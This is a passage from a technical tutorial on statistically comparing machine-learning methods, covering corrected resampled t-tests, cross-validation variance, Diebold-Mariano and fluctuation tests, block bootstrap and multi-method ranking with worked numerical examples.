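Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed assuming that a model's error on a test case depends on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which cases the training set contains. Under this assumption, the scores from two splits are correlated only because their test sets overlap, and the correlation ρ equals the share of the data used for testing. With 800 training cases and 200 test cases, ρ is 0.2.

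Let d be the standard deviation we observe among the K paired differences. Since d² estimates s²(1 − ρ), the variance of the average difference is approximately

d² × (1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)) = d² × (1/K + test cases/training cases)

An ordinary t-test uses only d²/K. Suppose that A beats B by 0.02 on average over 20 Monte Carlo splits at 80/20, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.03:

- The ordinary test has a standard error of 0.03 × √(1/20) = 0.0067, so t = 0.02/0.0067 = 2.98.
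- The corrected test has a standard error of 0.03 × √(1/20 + 1/4) = 0.0164, so t = 0.02/0.0164 = 1.22.

With 20 splits, t must exceed 2.09 to be significant at the 5% level. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.008 and the corrected test about 0.24. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.006 to 0.034 under the ordinary test and widens to between −0.014 and 0.054 under the corrected test.

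If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, running 200 splits would raise the ordinary t to 9.4, and anyone with enough computing time could make almost any difference significant. The corrected t could never exceed 0.02/(0.03 × √0.25) = 1.33, however many splits were run.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 cases. They drew 500 datasets of 300 cases each from it and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour method. At a significance level of 10%, the ordinary test raised false alarms far more than 10% of the time. The corrected test was usually about right or slightly too cautious. Using more than 15 splits barely improved its chance of detecting a real difference.

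The correction is only as good as the assumption about ρ, which nobody can check from a single dataset. With the same 20 differences, other values of ρ lead to different conclusions:

| True correlation between splits | t |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 2.98 |
| 0.05 | 2.08 |
| 0.2 (corrected test) | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 |

The correlation may be below 0.2 if retrained models make different mistakes on the same test cases. Because the training sets share most of their cases, it may instead be above 0.2 if model quality depends heavily on the dataset.

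Nadeau and Bengio's alternative is to split the dataset into two random halves, run the whole cross-validation on each, and use half the squared difference between the two results as an estimate of the variance. They repeat this 5 to 10 times with different halves and average the estimates, which requires 5 to 10 times more computing. The average is unbiased for a dataset of half the size, so it is probably too large for the full one.

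### What extra splits are worth in test data

Eve and colleagues express the benefit of repeated splitting as a "sample gain". A gain of 5 means the average over the splits has as little test noise as a single split with five times as many test cases.

To measure it, they estimated each trained model's true performance by scoring it on 100,000 extra cases of simulated regression data. They then subtracted that result from the model's score on its own small test set. The difference is almost entirely test noise. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 simulated datasets, with 1,000 training cases per split and 20% of each dataset held out for testing.

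| Method | Gain after 20 splits | Gain after 200 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| ExtraTrees (averages 200 randomised decision trees) | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 6.8 | 10 |
| Random features (ridge regression on randomly transformed inputs) | 8.6 | 15 |

The variance formula explains the first two rows. If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of test cases, the gain is s² divided by the variance of the average:

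gain = K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

where ω is the correlation between the test noise of two splits. If every retrained model made the same mistakes, ω would be 0.2, because two random test sets of 20% share a fifth of their cases on average. The formula then gives a gain of 4.9 after 200 splits, and it can never exceed 5. This makes sense, since the best we can do with such models is to use the whole dataset, which is five times the size of one test set, for testing.

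The neural network and the random-features method went further because their retrained models make different mistakes on the same cases, and averaging removes some of that noise too. Eve and colleagues estimate ω from the first three splits by checking how similar the models' errors are on the test cases they share. If ω is close to 0.2, there is little point in adding more splits. The check needs an error for each case, so it works for accuracy but not for AUC.

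They found similar gains on real data, up to about 11 after 20 splits. The two tasks were detecting cancer in microscope images and predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews.

The gain leaves out the noise that comes from training on a lucky or unlucky dataset, because subtracting each model's true score removes it. This noise is part of the uncertainty about a method, and the splits of one dataset share most of it. Eve and colleagues note that the covariance between the raw scores is typically 10 to 1,000 times as large as the covariance after the subtraction. A gain of 15 therefore doesn't mean that a method's average score is as reliable as it would be with 15 times as much data.

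### Right order, no significance

Eve and colleagues also tested whether more splits make it easier to find the better method. On the cancer images, they trained three neural networks on small datasets and used the networks' average accuracy on 244,912 other images to determine their true order. They ran each comparison on 50 different datasets. The last column shows how often the corrected t-test found a significant difference in the right direction.

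| Better network | Worse network | Training images | True gap | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Significant, 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | DenseNet121 | 240 | 0.009 | 46% | 82% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet101 | 240 | 0.025 | 62% | 96% | 0% |
| DenseNet121 | WideResNet101 | 400 | 0.036 | 72% | 100% | 10% |
| MobileNetV2 | WideResNet101 | 640 | 0.040 | 74% | 100% | 26% |

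Twenty splits were much better than one at finding the right order, but the test rarely found the difference significant. In 9 of the 14 comparisons with a real difference, the test with 20 splits was not significant in any of the 50 runs. More splits don't help much because the test-to-training ratio of 0.25 stays in the formula. Even with unlimited splits, the average difference has to be nearly as large as the standard deviation of the differences to be significant.

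The correction was probably too strict for these networks. In the third row, only 10% of the runs had a t above 2.09. If the t-values were spread as widely as the test assumes, their average would be about 0.8 and about a fifth of the runs would have put the wrong network ahead, but none of the 50 did. The true correlation between splits may therefore be well below 0.2, which would fit the evidence that retrained networks make different mistakes. The test was also cautious when each network was compared with itself, giving false alarms in fewer than 3% of runs on average at a nominal 5%.

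On the Yelp reviews, repeated splitting also changed which network looked better. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most individual splits, but it occasionally failed to learn, so BERT's average accuracy was 0.006 higher. BERT came out ahead in 24% of runs with a single split and in 56% with 20 splits. Someone who will train a model once and can discard a failed one might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, so reporting how often each method won is useful alongside the average difference.

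### Why balanced splits have less noise

The variance formula applies to any set of splits with equal variances and covariances, but it doesn't show how to choose the splits. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives an exact expression for the variance that shows how to choose them.

Each case affects the cross-validated score in two ways. It counts directly when it is in a test set, and it changes the models when it is in a training set. Let v be a case's share of all the test evaluations and w its share of all the training use. The main part of the variance is

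V × (sum of v²) + T × (sum of w²) + 2C × (sum of v × w)

Here V measures how much cases differ in their effect as test cases, T how much they differ in their effect as training cases, and C how the two effects vary together. The exact expression adds terms for the joint effects of two or more cases.

The shares v add up to 1, and so do the shares w. For a dataset of n cases, the main part is smallest when every share is 1/n, and it then equals (V + T + 2C)/n. K-fold achieves this because it tests every case equally often. Monte Carlo cross-validation doesn't, so it has extra variance. If T and C are negligible and 20% of the cases are in each test set, the extra variance is 4/S of the minimum with S splits:

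| Training runs | Extra variance of Monte Carlo over five-fold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 200 | 2% |

In the earlier example with s = 0.04, one run of five-fold cross-validation would give a standard error of 0.018, which Monte Carlo splitting approaches only after hundreds of splits.

O'Connell and Speiser separate the total variance into sampling variance, which comes from the dataset, and split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. Repeating K-fold R times divides the split noise by R and leaves the sampling variance unchanged. Suppose we repeat five-fold cross-validation ten times on 1,000 cases and the ten averages all lie between 0.838 and 0.842. This agreement shows only that the split noise is small. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.012 from sampling alone, so reporting the spread of the ten averages as the uncertainty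 would understate it.

The identity also implies that leave-one-out need not have high variance, though many people expect it to because its training sets are nearly identical. O'Connell and Speiser show that, for K-fold, the overlap between training sets adds the same amount to the main part of the variance whatever K is. Leave-one-out has no split noise, and under conditions they consider typical it has the lowest variance of any K-fold design. They also give examples where these conditions fail.

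AUC is an exception because it compares pairs of cases, one positive and one negative. A dataset with 40 positives and 160 negatives has 6,400 such pairs. Five-fold puts 8 positives and 32 negatives in each fold, so it compares only 5 × 256 = 1,280 pairs, and ten-fold compares only 640. More folds therefore add noise, and leave-one-out doesn't work because it never tests a pair. Paired K-fold avoids losing pairs by dividing the positives and negatives into folds separately and testing every combination of a positive fold and a negative fold. With five folds of each, this takes 25 training runs and covers all 6,400 pairs.

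To check the theory, O'Connell and Speiser simulated 100,000 datasets for each setting with a simple smoothing method and compared the measured variances with the predictions. When the predictions included the terms for pairs of cases, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the prediction in all 51 comparisons. When the score was the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, T and C made up 45% of the main part of the variance, which formulas that treat the trained model as fixed would leave out.

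The identity applies to scores that average over cases, such as accuracy, or over pairs, such as AUC. The F-score and MCC are not averages of either kind, so the results don't apply to them directly. Testing every case equally often is still sensible when using them.

### Where the two 2026 papers agree

Both papers find that extra splits reduce the noise but don't remove the part that comes from having only one dataset. Both also find that K-fold has an advantage when there are few training runs. For DenseNet121 on the cancer images, Eve and colleagues measured a gain of 6.3 after one pass of five-fold, against 3.5 for five Monte Carlo splits. After 20 splits, the two designs did not clearly differ.

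Eve and colleagues recommend going well beyond five splits, which seems to conflict with O'Connell and Speiser's theory, where one pass of K-fold already has nearly the lowest possible variance on a large dataset. The difference is partly because Eve and colleagues mostly used Monte Carlo splits, which need many repetitions to match K-fold's variance. The learning method also matters, because in the theory repetition helps little only if the joint effects of several cases are small. When those effects are large, split noise can matter as much as sampling variance, and repetition reduces split noise. Repetition helped most for methods whose models changed most from one training run to the next, such as neural networks.

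The two papers also measure different things. The gain leaves out variation from the training data, which the identity includes, so a method could have a gain of 10 while its total variance hardly falls.

For comparing methods on a few hundred or a few thousand cases, the two papers together support K-fold cross-validation with the same folds for every method, repeated if the models are unstable. Stratified folds, which keep the share of positives about the same in each fold, require no extra training runs. Eve and colleagues found that they made little difference for three networks on balanced classes, but halved the single-split variance in accuracy for a fourth network that had barely learned anything.

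### When random splits mislead

Both papers assume that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. O'Connell and Speiser leave dependent cases to future work.

Data collected over time often break this assumption. If we shuffle cases from 2021 to 2024, some models train on 2024 and predict 2021, which is the time travel found in the defect-prediction benchmark. Even without this leak, the average score measures performance on a mix of the four years, not on the next year. If A is better than B in some years and worse in others, we have only four observations of that variation, even if we split the data 200 times. The corrected t-test doesn't account for this, because it corrects only for the overlap between test sets.

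Grouped cases cause a similar problem. Suppose a dataset has 600 messages, 30 from each of 20 people. In a random 80/20 split, practically every test message has other messages by the same person in the training set. A method that learns to recognise individual writers may then beat one that learns the general task, although it would lose on messages from new people. Putting all of a person's messages in the same fold prevents this overlap. With five folds, each test set then has only four people, and the scores will vary more from fold to fold. That larger spread better reflects the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 people.

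Random splits also mislead if we tune on the test part. Suppose we try 20 settings of one method, all with a true accuracy of 0.84, on a test set of 200 cases. Each score has a standard error of 0.026. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would be about 0.89 on average, so the method would appear to beat an equally good competitor that we tried with only one setting. The advantage is smaller in practice because the settings are tested on the same cases, which makes their scores correlated. Repeating the splits reduces it further but doesn't eliminate it, since we can still choose a setting that happens to suit this dataset.

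Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the method, which is valid as long as the search uses only the training part of each split. They scored 12 candidate settings with three-fold cross-validation inside the training part, then trained the method with the best setting on that whole part. That takes 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 training runs per split, or 740 for 20 splits. Tuning the neural network this way raised its gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, because the search chose different settings on different splits and the resulting models made more varied mistakes.

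## How can a comparison across time windows be tested?

Splitting one dataset again and again tells us little about how a comparison will change from one year to the next. For that we need scores from several windows. Suppose that we retrain methods A and B before each of eight half-year windows, test both on the same cases, and subtract B's F-score from A's:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
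|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

A leads in six of the eight windows, and its average lead is 0.02. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.025. How strongly this supports A depends on how accurate that standard deviation is and whether the windows are independent.

### What a standard deviation across windows mixes together

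Sampling noise, changes in the share of positives, drift and retraining all contribute to the standard deviation of a method's score across windows.

We can estimate how much of the variation across windows comes from sampling noise. Suppose a method's F-score has a standard deviation of 0.08 over eight windows of 200 cases each. If each window resembles the 200-case table, sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.065. Variances of independent sources add, so sampling noise accounts for 0.065²/0.08², or about two thirds, of the variance. The other sources together have a standard deviation of about √(0.08² − 0.065²) = 0.047.

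To separate the possible causes of score differences between windows, we can recalculate every window's score at the same share of positives, and retrain the method several times for one window to see how much its score changes. Drift probably explains most of the remaining difference.

The example also shows a problem with fixed limits, such as the 0.05 used on defect predictors. With 200 cases per window, this method would exceed that limit even if only the test cases changed.

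### How uncertain the standard deviation is

A standard deviation from a few windows is a rough estimate. If the windows are independent and the scores follow a bell curve, the chi-squared distribution gives a 95% interval for the true value. To get the interval, we multiply the observed standard deviation by these factors:

| Number of windows | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 |
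| 8 | 0.66 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 |

In the example, the true standard deviation of the differences could be from 0.017 to 0.051. If a method's score has an observed standard deviation of 0.04 over eight windows, the true value could be between 0.026 and 0.081, so we can't tell whether it is above or below 0.05.

Claims that one method is more stable than another have the same problem. With eight windows and uncorrelated scores, one method's standard deviation has to be about 2.2 times the other's before the difference is significant at the 5% level.

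### Three simple tests

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, 0.025/√8 = 0.0089. This gives t = 2.26 and, with eight windows, a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the average difference is −0.001 to 0.041. The test assumes that the windows are independent and that the differences roughly follow a bell curve.

The sign test makes fewer assumptions but uses only the direction of each difference, so it doesn't account for A's wins being larger than its losses. If each method were equally likely to win any window, the probability that one of them would win at least six of eight would be 74/256, so p = 0.29. With eight windows, the test reaches the 5% level only if one method wins all of them. With five windows it never does, because even five wins out of five give p = 0.06.

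The sign-flip test uses the sizes of the differences but doesn't assume they are normally distributed. If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs, and 22 of them give an average at least as far from zero as 0.02, so p = 22/256 ≈ 0.09.

None of the three results is significant at the 5% level, but this is weak evidence that the methods are equal. If the true average gap were 0.02 and the true standard deviation 0.025, the t-test would reach significance only about half the time with eight windows. It would need about 15 windows to reach significance 80% of the time.

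### Windows that share data

All three tests assume independent windows. If each window covers a year and starts six months after the previous one, neighbouring windows share half of their test cases, so an unusual batch of cases affects the differences measured in two windows. Eight such windows cover only 4.5 years of data.

If the differences in neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.5 and the others are uncorrelated, the true variance of the average difference is 1.9 times what the formula for independent windows gives. The overlap also makes the differences look more alike, so we underestimate their spread. Together, these effects make the calculated standard error about 1.5 times too small, so a t of 2.26 should be about 1.5.

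Shared training data can make the results from different windows dependent even when the test periods are separate. If each model trains on the latest three years, the models for two neighbouring half-year windows have five sixths of their training data in common. Something unusual in that data can favour A in both windows. The dependence is strongest when we train each method once and test the same two models in every window, and we then can't tell from the eight differences how retraining would affect the comparison.

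The corrected resampled t-test doesn't solve these problems, because its correction is for random splits of one dataset.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists often compare forecasts whose errors are related over time. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1994) introduced the standard test, which uses the difference d between the two forecasts' losses, such as their squared errors, at each time. For the F-score, the loss can be 1 minus the score in each window, which gives the differences in our example with the signs reversed.

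With P differences and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ₁ is the covariance between differences one step apart, γ₂ between differences two steps apart, and so on. Positive covariances increase σ̂, which makes the test less likely to find a difference. For forecasts made h periods ahead, the original rule is to include covariances up to h − 1 steps apart, because forecasts fewer than h steps apart are exposed to some of the same surprises. For overlapping windows, we would similarly include the covariances between windows that overlap.

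The test originally compared DM with a normal distribution. A 1997 correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold multiplies DM by

√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P)

and uses the t-distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. When h = 1 this is exactly the paired t-test. Applied to the eight differences, versions of the test disagree widely:

| Version | Steps counted | Statistic | p-value |
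|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal distribution | 0 | 2.41 | 0.02 |
| 1997 correction | 0 | 2.26 | 0.06 |
| 1997 correction | 1 | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| 1997 correction | 2 | None | None |
| Declining weights, normal distribution | 2 | 4.90 | 0.000001 |

The fourth row has no result because the estimated variance is negative. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that this happens often with small samples and forecasts made several steps ahead. The version in the last row gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, which prevents negative variances, but the variance it estimates here is far too small to be believable.

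These results come from estimating correlations from eight numbers. The estimated correlation between neighbouring differences is −0.23, but such estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 even if the true correlation were zero. With so few windows, choosing windows that don't overlap and using the t-test is better than relying on an estimated correction.

### How the test behaves with more data

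Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, measured how often versions of the test raise a false alarm. They compared a forecast that is always zero with one that averages recent observations, in a simulation where the two are equally accurate. These are the false alarm rates of a 5% test with 25 observations, averaged over four lengths of training history:

| Version | 1 step ahead | 3 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
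|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 12% | 35% |
| 1997 correction | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| Declining weights, normal distribution | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| More steps, adjusted critical values | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The last row is an example of "fixed-smoothing", which counts covariances over more steps and raises the significance threshold to allow for the extra uncertainty in the variance estimate. The higher threshold is necessary because, with 75 observations, counting the same number of steps but keeping the normal distribution's threshold gave false alarm rates of 10% to 12%.

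Fixed-smoothing prevents false alarms, but it can't make up for a small sample. In the same study, with 75 observations, the most powerful version of the test detected a real difference between two forecasts only 13% of the time, after every version was adjusted to the same false alarm rate. With 1,000 observations, most versions detected the difference more than 70% of the time for one-step-ahead forecasts.

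The choice of test version can also change whether a difference is significant in real data. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a forecast of no change, over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test, the 1997 correction and the version with declining weights all gave significant results at the 5% level, but none of the fixed-smoothing tests did. They recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the two groups of tests disagree. Eight windows are very few by these standards. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares machine-learning forecasts of inflation with a traditional model, and it uses the 1997 correction because it treats even 204 to 208 observations as a modest sample.

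Calculating losses per day or week instead of per half-year gives more observations. This works for accuracy, which is an average over cases, but weekly F-scores can be extremely noisy. Shin and Schor's package also includes a simple alternative, which divides the period into blocks, averages the differences within each block and runs a t-test on the block averages. With four blocks of two windows, our example gives t = 4.38 and p = 0.02. With two blocks of four windows, the averages are both exactly 0.02, so the estimated spread is zero and t is infinite.

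Even a large number of observations may contain little information. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecasts of a range that the outcome should rarely leave. If the test period has hardly any misses (outcomes outside the range), the narrower range scores better simply because it is narrow, and the Diebold-Mariano test comes out in its favour. If the outcome has a 1% chance per day of falling outside the range, there is a 37% chance of no misses in 100 days, and in that case the test will favour the narrower range even if it is not better. The effective sample size is the number of misses, just as the number of positives matters most for the F-score.

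The test also assumes that the differences are stationary, meaning that their average and spread don't change over time. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) calls this a key assumption, along with the requirement that correlations fade quickly. The spread does change if some windows have far fewer cases than others, because their differences vary more. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* handles a changing spread with a "wild" bootstrap, which multiplies each difference by a random number, so noisy periods remain noisy in the resampled data.

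Diebold's retrospective, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, adds that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not the models behind them. A significant result therefore applies to the predictions that A and B made in those windows. Extending it to the methods also requires assuming that retraining would produce similar models.

### The block bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap draws observations one at a time, which destroys any relation between neighbours. The block bootstrap keeps neighbours together by drawing runs of consecutive observations. For the eight differences and blocks of two windows:

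1. List the seven possible blocks: windows 1 and 2, windows 2 and 3, and so on up to windows 7 and 8.
2. Draw four blocks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and join them into a new series of eight differences.
3. Calculate the average of the new series.
4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages.

There are 7⁴ = 2,401 possible series, few enough to compute the interval exactly. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.031, which excludes zero. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence and would normally widen the interval if neighbouring differences are positively correlated. But blocks of four windows allow only 25 possible series, whose averages all fall between 0.013 and 0.023. An interval based on so few series would be narrow but almost worthless.

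The method assumes that the series is stationary, that dependence fades within the length of a block, and that there are many blocks to draw from. Eight windows are too few, but the cases inside them may provide enough blocks. Eight half-years contain about 208 weeks, so we can draw blocks of, say, eight consecutive weeks, keep both models' predictions for every case, and calculate the F-scores and their difference on the combined cases. Repeating this gives an interval for A's lead over the whole period. The interval accounts for dependence over a few weeks but not for slower changes, such as a drift that favours A for two years.

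To compare methods over several tasks, Pollet and McDermott resampled both patients and tasks. They drew patients 2,000 times, using the same draw for all methods and tasks on one database. Their intervals exclude variation from retraining, because retraining every method for each draw would have taken too much computing. To compare methods across windows, we could likewise resample both windows and cases.

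### Does the better method change?

All the tests so far assess the average difference over the whole period. If A leads by 0.03 for four windows and trails by 0.03 for the next four, the average is zero and these tests detect no difference.

A single test over a long period can miss a decline in a method's relative accuracy. Shin and Schor report Diebold-Mariano statistics for professional forecasts of the US Treasury bill rate four quarters ahead, compared with a forecast of no change. Positive values favour the professionals. The statistic was 2.82 for 1987 to 1996, 1.07 for 1997 to 2006 and −0.47 for 2007 to 2016, but 1.76 for all 30 years together.

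Giacomini and Rossi designed the fluctuation test for such cases. A draft version, Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, describes it, and the published version is Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a rolling length m, such as half of the P differences.
2. Average the first m differences, then move forward one step at a time and average again until the end.
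3. Divide each average by σ̂/√m, where σ̂ comes from the whole series and allows for correlation between neighbours.
4. Compare the largest result, ignoring its sign, with a critical value that depends on m/P.

The critical value is higher than the usual 1.96 because we pick the most extreme of many averages. At the 5% level it is 3.39 if m is a tenth of the series, 2.78 if m is half and 2.25 if m is nine tenths.

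With m = 4, the five rolling averages in our example are 0.020, 0.0175, 0.0125, 0.0225 and 0.020. The largest gives 0.0225/(0.025/√4) = 1.8, well below 2.78.

The null hypothesis is that the two methods perform equally well at every point in time, so the result can also be significant when one method is always ahead by the same margin. To find out whether the order changed, we need to plot the rolling averages and check whether they cross the upper boundary in one period and the lower boundary in another.

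Giacomini and Rossi's one-time reversal test is better at separating a constant lead from a change. It sums two statistics. The first measures the average difference over the whole period, and the second measures the largest change in that difference before and after a break, trying every break date in the middle 70% of the series. If the sum is significant, each statistic is compared with its own critical value. If only the first is significant, the test indicates a constant lead, and if only the second is, it indicates a change. If both are significant, the test can't attribute the result to one cause. In our example the sum is about 5.9, below the critical value of 9.83, and the second statistic contributes only 0.8, so there is no sign of a break.

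Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, instead suggest using standard tests for a structural break in the average of the loss differences. These tests fit the question of whether A's lead changed, because a constant lead satisfies their null hypothesis.

*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) compares two models of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One predicts the rate from the difference between the two countries' interest rates, and the other is a random walk, which predicts no change. Since 1973 their average squared errors have been almost the same (0.0249 and 0.0245), and tests of the average find no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

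Data preparation can also create an apparent change in relative performance. Giacomini and Rossi compared a model of the European economy based on economic theory with purely statistical models, using 145 quarters of data and rolling windows of 70 quarters. The theory-based model seemed to improve sharply in the early 1990s. But Giacomini and Rossi had first removed a trend fitted to the whole sample, which uses future data at every date. When they fitted the trend separately in each window, the model's apparent advantage over the statistical models disappeared.

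### Why eight windows are too few for these tests

The critical values for the fluctuation test come from simulations of a continuous process approximated by 400 points, so they suit long series. The test also assumes that the variance of the differences is stable overall. In simulations, it gives too many false positives when the rolling window is very short.

With eight windows, the fluctuation test can also miss an obvious reversal. Suppose that A leads by exactly 0.03 in the first four windows and trails by exactly 0.03 in the last four, with no noise. The standard deviation of the whole series is about 0.032, because it includes the reversal itself. The largest statistic is 0.03 × √4/0.032 = 1.9, below the critical value of 2.78. The one-time reversal test gives at most 8.0, also below its critical value of 9.83. We would need roughly twice as many windows for the fluctuation test to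 detect even this perfect reversal.

The choice of rolling length also affects the result. Krueger's R implementation accepts only lengths from 10% to 90% of the series, in steps of 10%. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) describes the fluctuation test as the closest classical comparison to its own method, but notes that the test requires a fixed window length and forecasting horizon. The paper's method searches over both.

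People who rerun a 5% test every half-year as new data arrive will eventually get a false alarm. Giacomini and Rossi's draft includes a sequential test that controls the total risk of a false alarm over all the later checks by raising the critical value as data accumulate. If two models fitted equally well over the first T observations, the 5% critical value after t observations is √(2.7955² + ln(t/T)). If T is 8, the critical value is 2.87 after 12 observations.

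### Stability checks

Simple checks can show whether a conclusion depends on a particular window or choice, even when there are too few windows for a formal test.

B leads in two of the eight windows, so the reversal rate relative to the average order is 25%. If we compare every window with every other, 12 of the 28 pairs have different leaders, which gives a rate of 43%. Both rates describe the same results, so a report has to state which comparison it uses.

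When there are several methods, one test is to calculate Kendall's tau between the rankings in each pair of windows and check whether it falls as the windows get further apart in time. Drift usually lowers tau as the distance grows, whereas sampling noise gives roughly the same tau at any distance. Tau is imprecise when there are few methods. For two random rankings of five methods, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.41, so a tau of 0.4 between two windows is weak evidence of agreement.

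For each method, also record the rank spread, meaning its best and worst rank over the windows, along with the gaps in score.

Next, we leave out one window at a time and repeat the calculation. In the example, A's average lead stays between 0.016 and 0.026 whichever window we remove, so no single window produces it. The p-value is less robust, falling to 0.02 without window 3 and rising to 0.13 without window 4. The choice of windows can therefore determine whether the result is significant.

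Varying the length and starting point of the windows also helps. If we average the differences over windows 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, A leads in all four pairs. If we start one window later and use 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, B leads in the first pair. Averaging is a shortcut, since the F-score of a combined window is not the average of the two F-scores. We should also repeat the comparison with different training histories, because Song and Ding found that the history length alone can change the ranking.

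### Comparing the reversals with noise

The next check is whether there are more reversals than noise alone would produce. Shuffling the methods' names, as Kendiukhov did with gene-network rankings, doesn't test this. Pollet and McDermott's similar test, which compared the agreement between their rankings with the agreement in a million random rankings, doesn't either.

Instead, we shuffle the cases between windows:

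1. Keep both models' predictions for every test case, along with the true class.
2. Reassign the cases to windows at random, keeping each window's number of positives and negatives.
3. Recalculate both methods' scores in every window and count the reversals.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more, and find the share of shuffles with at least as many reversals as the real data.

A small share means that the windows differ in ways that matter for the comparison, beyond their proportion of positives. If some cases are related, such as those from the same customer or week, we should shuffle them as groups. Otherwise the shuffled windows will have too little noise.

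With few windows, the number of reversals contains little information. If A's true lead is 0.02 in every window and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.025, B has a 21% chance of winning each window. We would then expect 1.7 reversals in eight windows, and we observed two. Rejecting a constant lead of 0.02 at the 5% level would take at least five reversals, which would mean B won most of the windows.

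The sizes of the differences are more informative than the number of reversals. Suppose the paired bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.025 for the difference in each window. The squared distances of the eight differences from their average add up to 0.0044. Dividing this by 0.025² gives 7.0, which equals the value expected from noise alone, the number of windows minus one. If more cases per window reduced the standard error to 0.015, the result would be 19.6, well above the 5% critical value of 14.1. That would indicate that A's advantage really varies from window to window. The shuffling test can also use the sum of squared distances in place of the number of reversals.

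### What to report

A report of a comparison across windows should contain enough detail for readers to run these checks themselves:

- Both methods' scores and the paired difference in every window. Separate averages and standard deviations are not enough.
- The number of test cases and the share of positives in every window. Readers need these to estimate the sampling noise and to see whether a change in the class balance could explain a reversal.
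- The average difference with a confidence interval, the number of windows, and the method that produced the interval. If the report gives a standard deviation, it should say whether it is for the scores or the differences.
- The dates of the training and test data for every window, any overlap, and whether the researchers retrained and retuned the methods each time.
- The results for other reasonable choices, such as a different window length or starting date. Kendiukhov recommends testing at least two versions of each such choice in gene-network studies and reporting the reversal rate, which usually requires no new training runs.
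- The period and the kind of data that the claim covers.

For the example, the claim could read: "In eight half-year windows from January 2021 to December 2024, A's F-score was on average 0.02 higher than B's (95% interval from a paired t-test: −0.001 to 0.041). A scored higher in six of the windows. Before each window, we retrained both methods on the previous three years of data."

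## What changes when many methods are ranked at once?

Most studies compare more than two methods, and the top of a long ranking is less certain than the winner of a single comparison. A method with a true lead of 0.02 over one rival, and a standard error of 0.04 in the paired difference, finishes ahead in about seven windows out of ten. If it has nine such rivals, all equally good, it has to beat all nine in the same window to come first, which happens only about 25% of the time if every score has the same amount of normally distributed noise.

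### The winner's curse

The top-scoring of several equally good methods scores too high for the same reason as the best of 20 settings of one method, an effect called the winner's curse. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten methods each have a true accuracy of 0.84 and are tested on 200 cases, the standard error is 0.026, so the winner's score will be about 0.04 too high on average.

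| Equally good methods | Average inflation of the top score | Chance that the winner also wins the next window | Chance that best and worst differ "significantly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.030 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.040 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.065 | 1% | nearly 100% |

The last column is the probability that an ordinary 5% test finds a difference between the top and bottom methods. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and when we test only the most extreme pair, the difference we find could have arisen by chance in any of the 45.

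The inflation figures assume independent scores. If shared test cases gave the scores a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for ten methods would fall from 0.040 to 0.028. The last two columns would not change, because they depend only on the differences between methods.

### The Friedman test and the critical difference

The usual procedure for many methods on many datasets or windows works with ranks. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, describe the steps. We rank the k methods in each of N windows, with 1 for the best, and average each method's ranks. The Friedman test then asks whether the average ranks R differ by more than chance would produce if all the methods were equally good:

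χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4)

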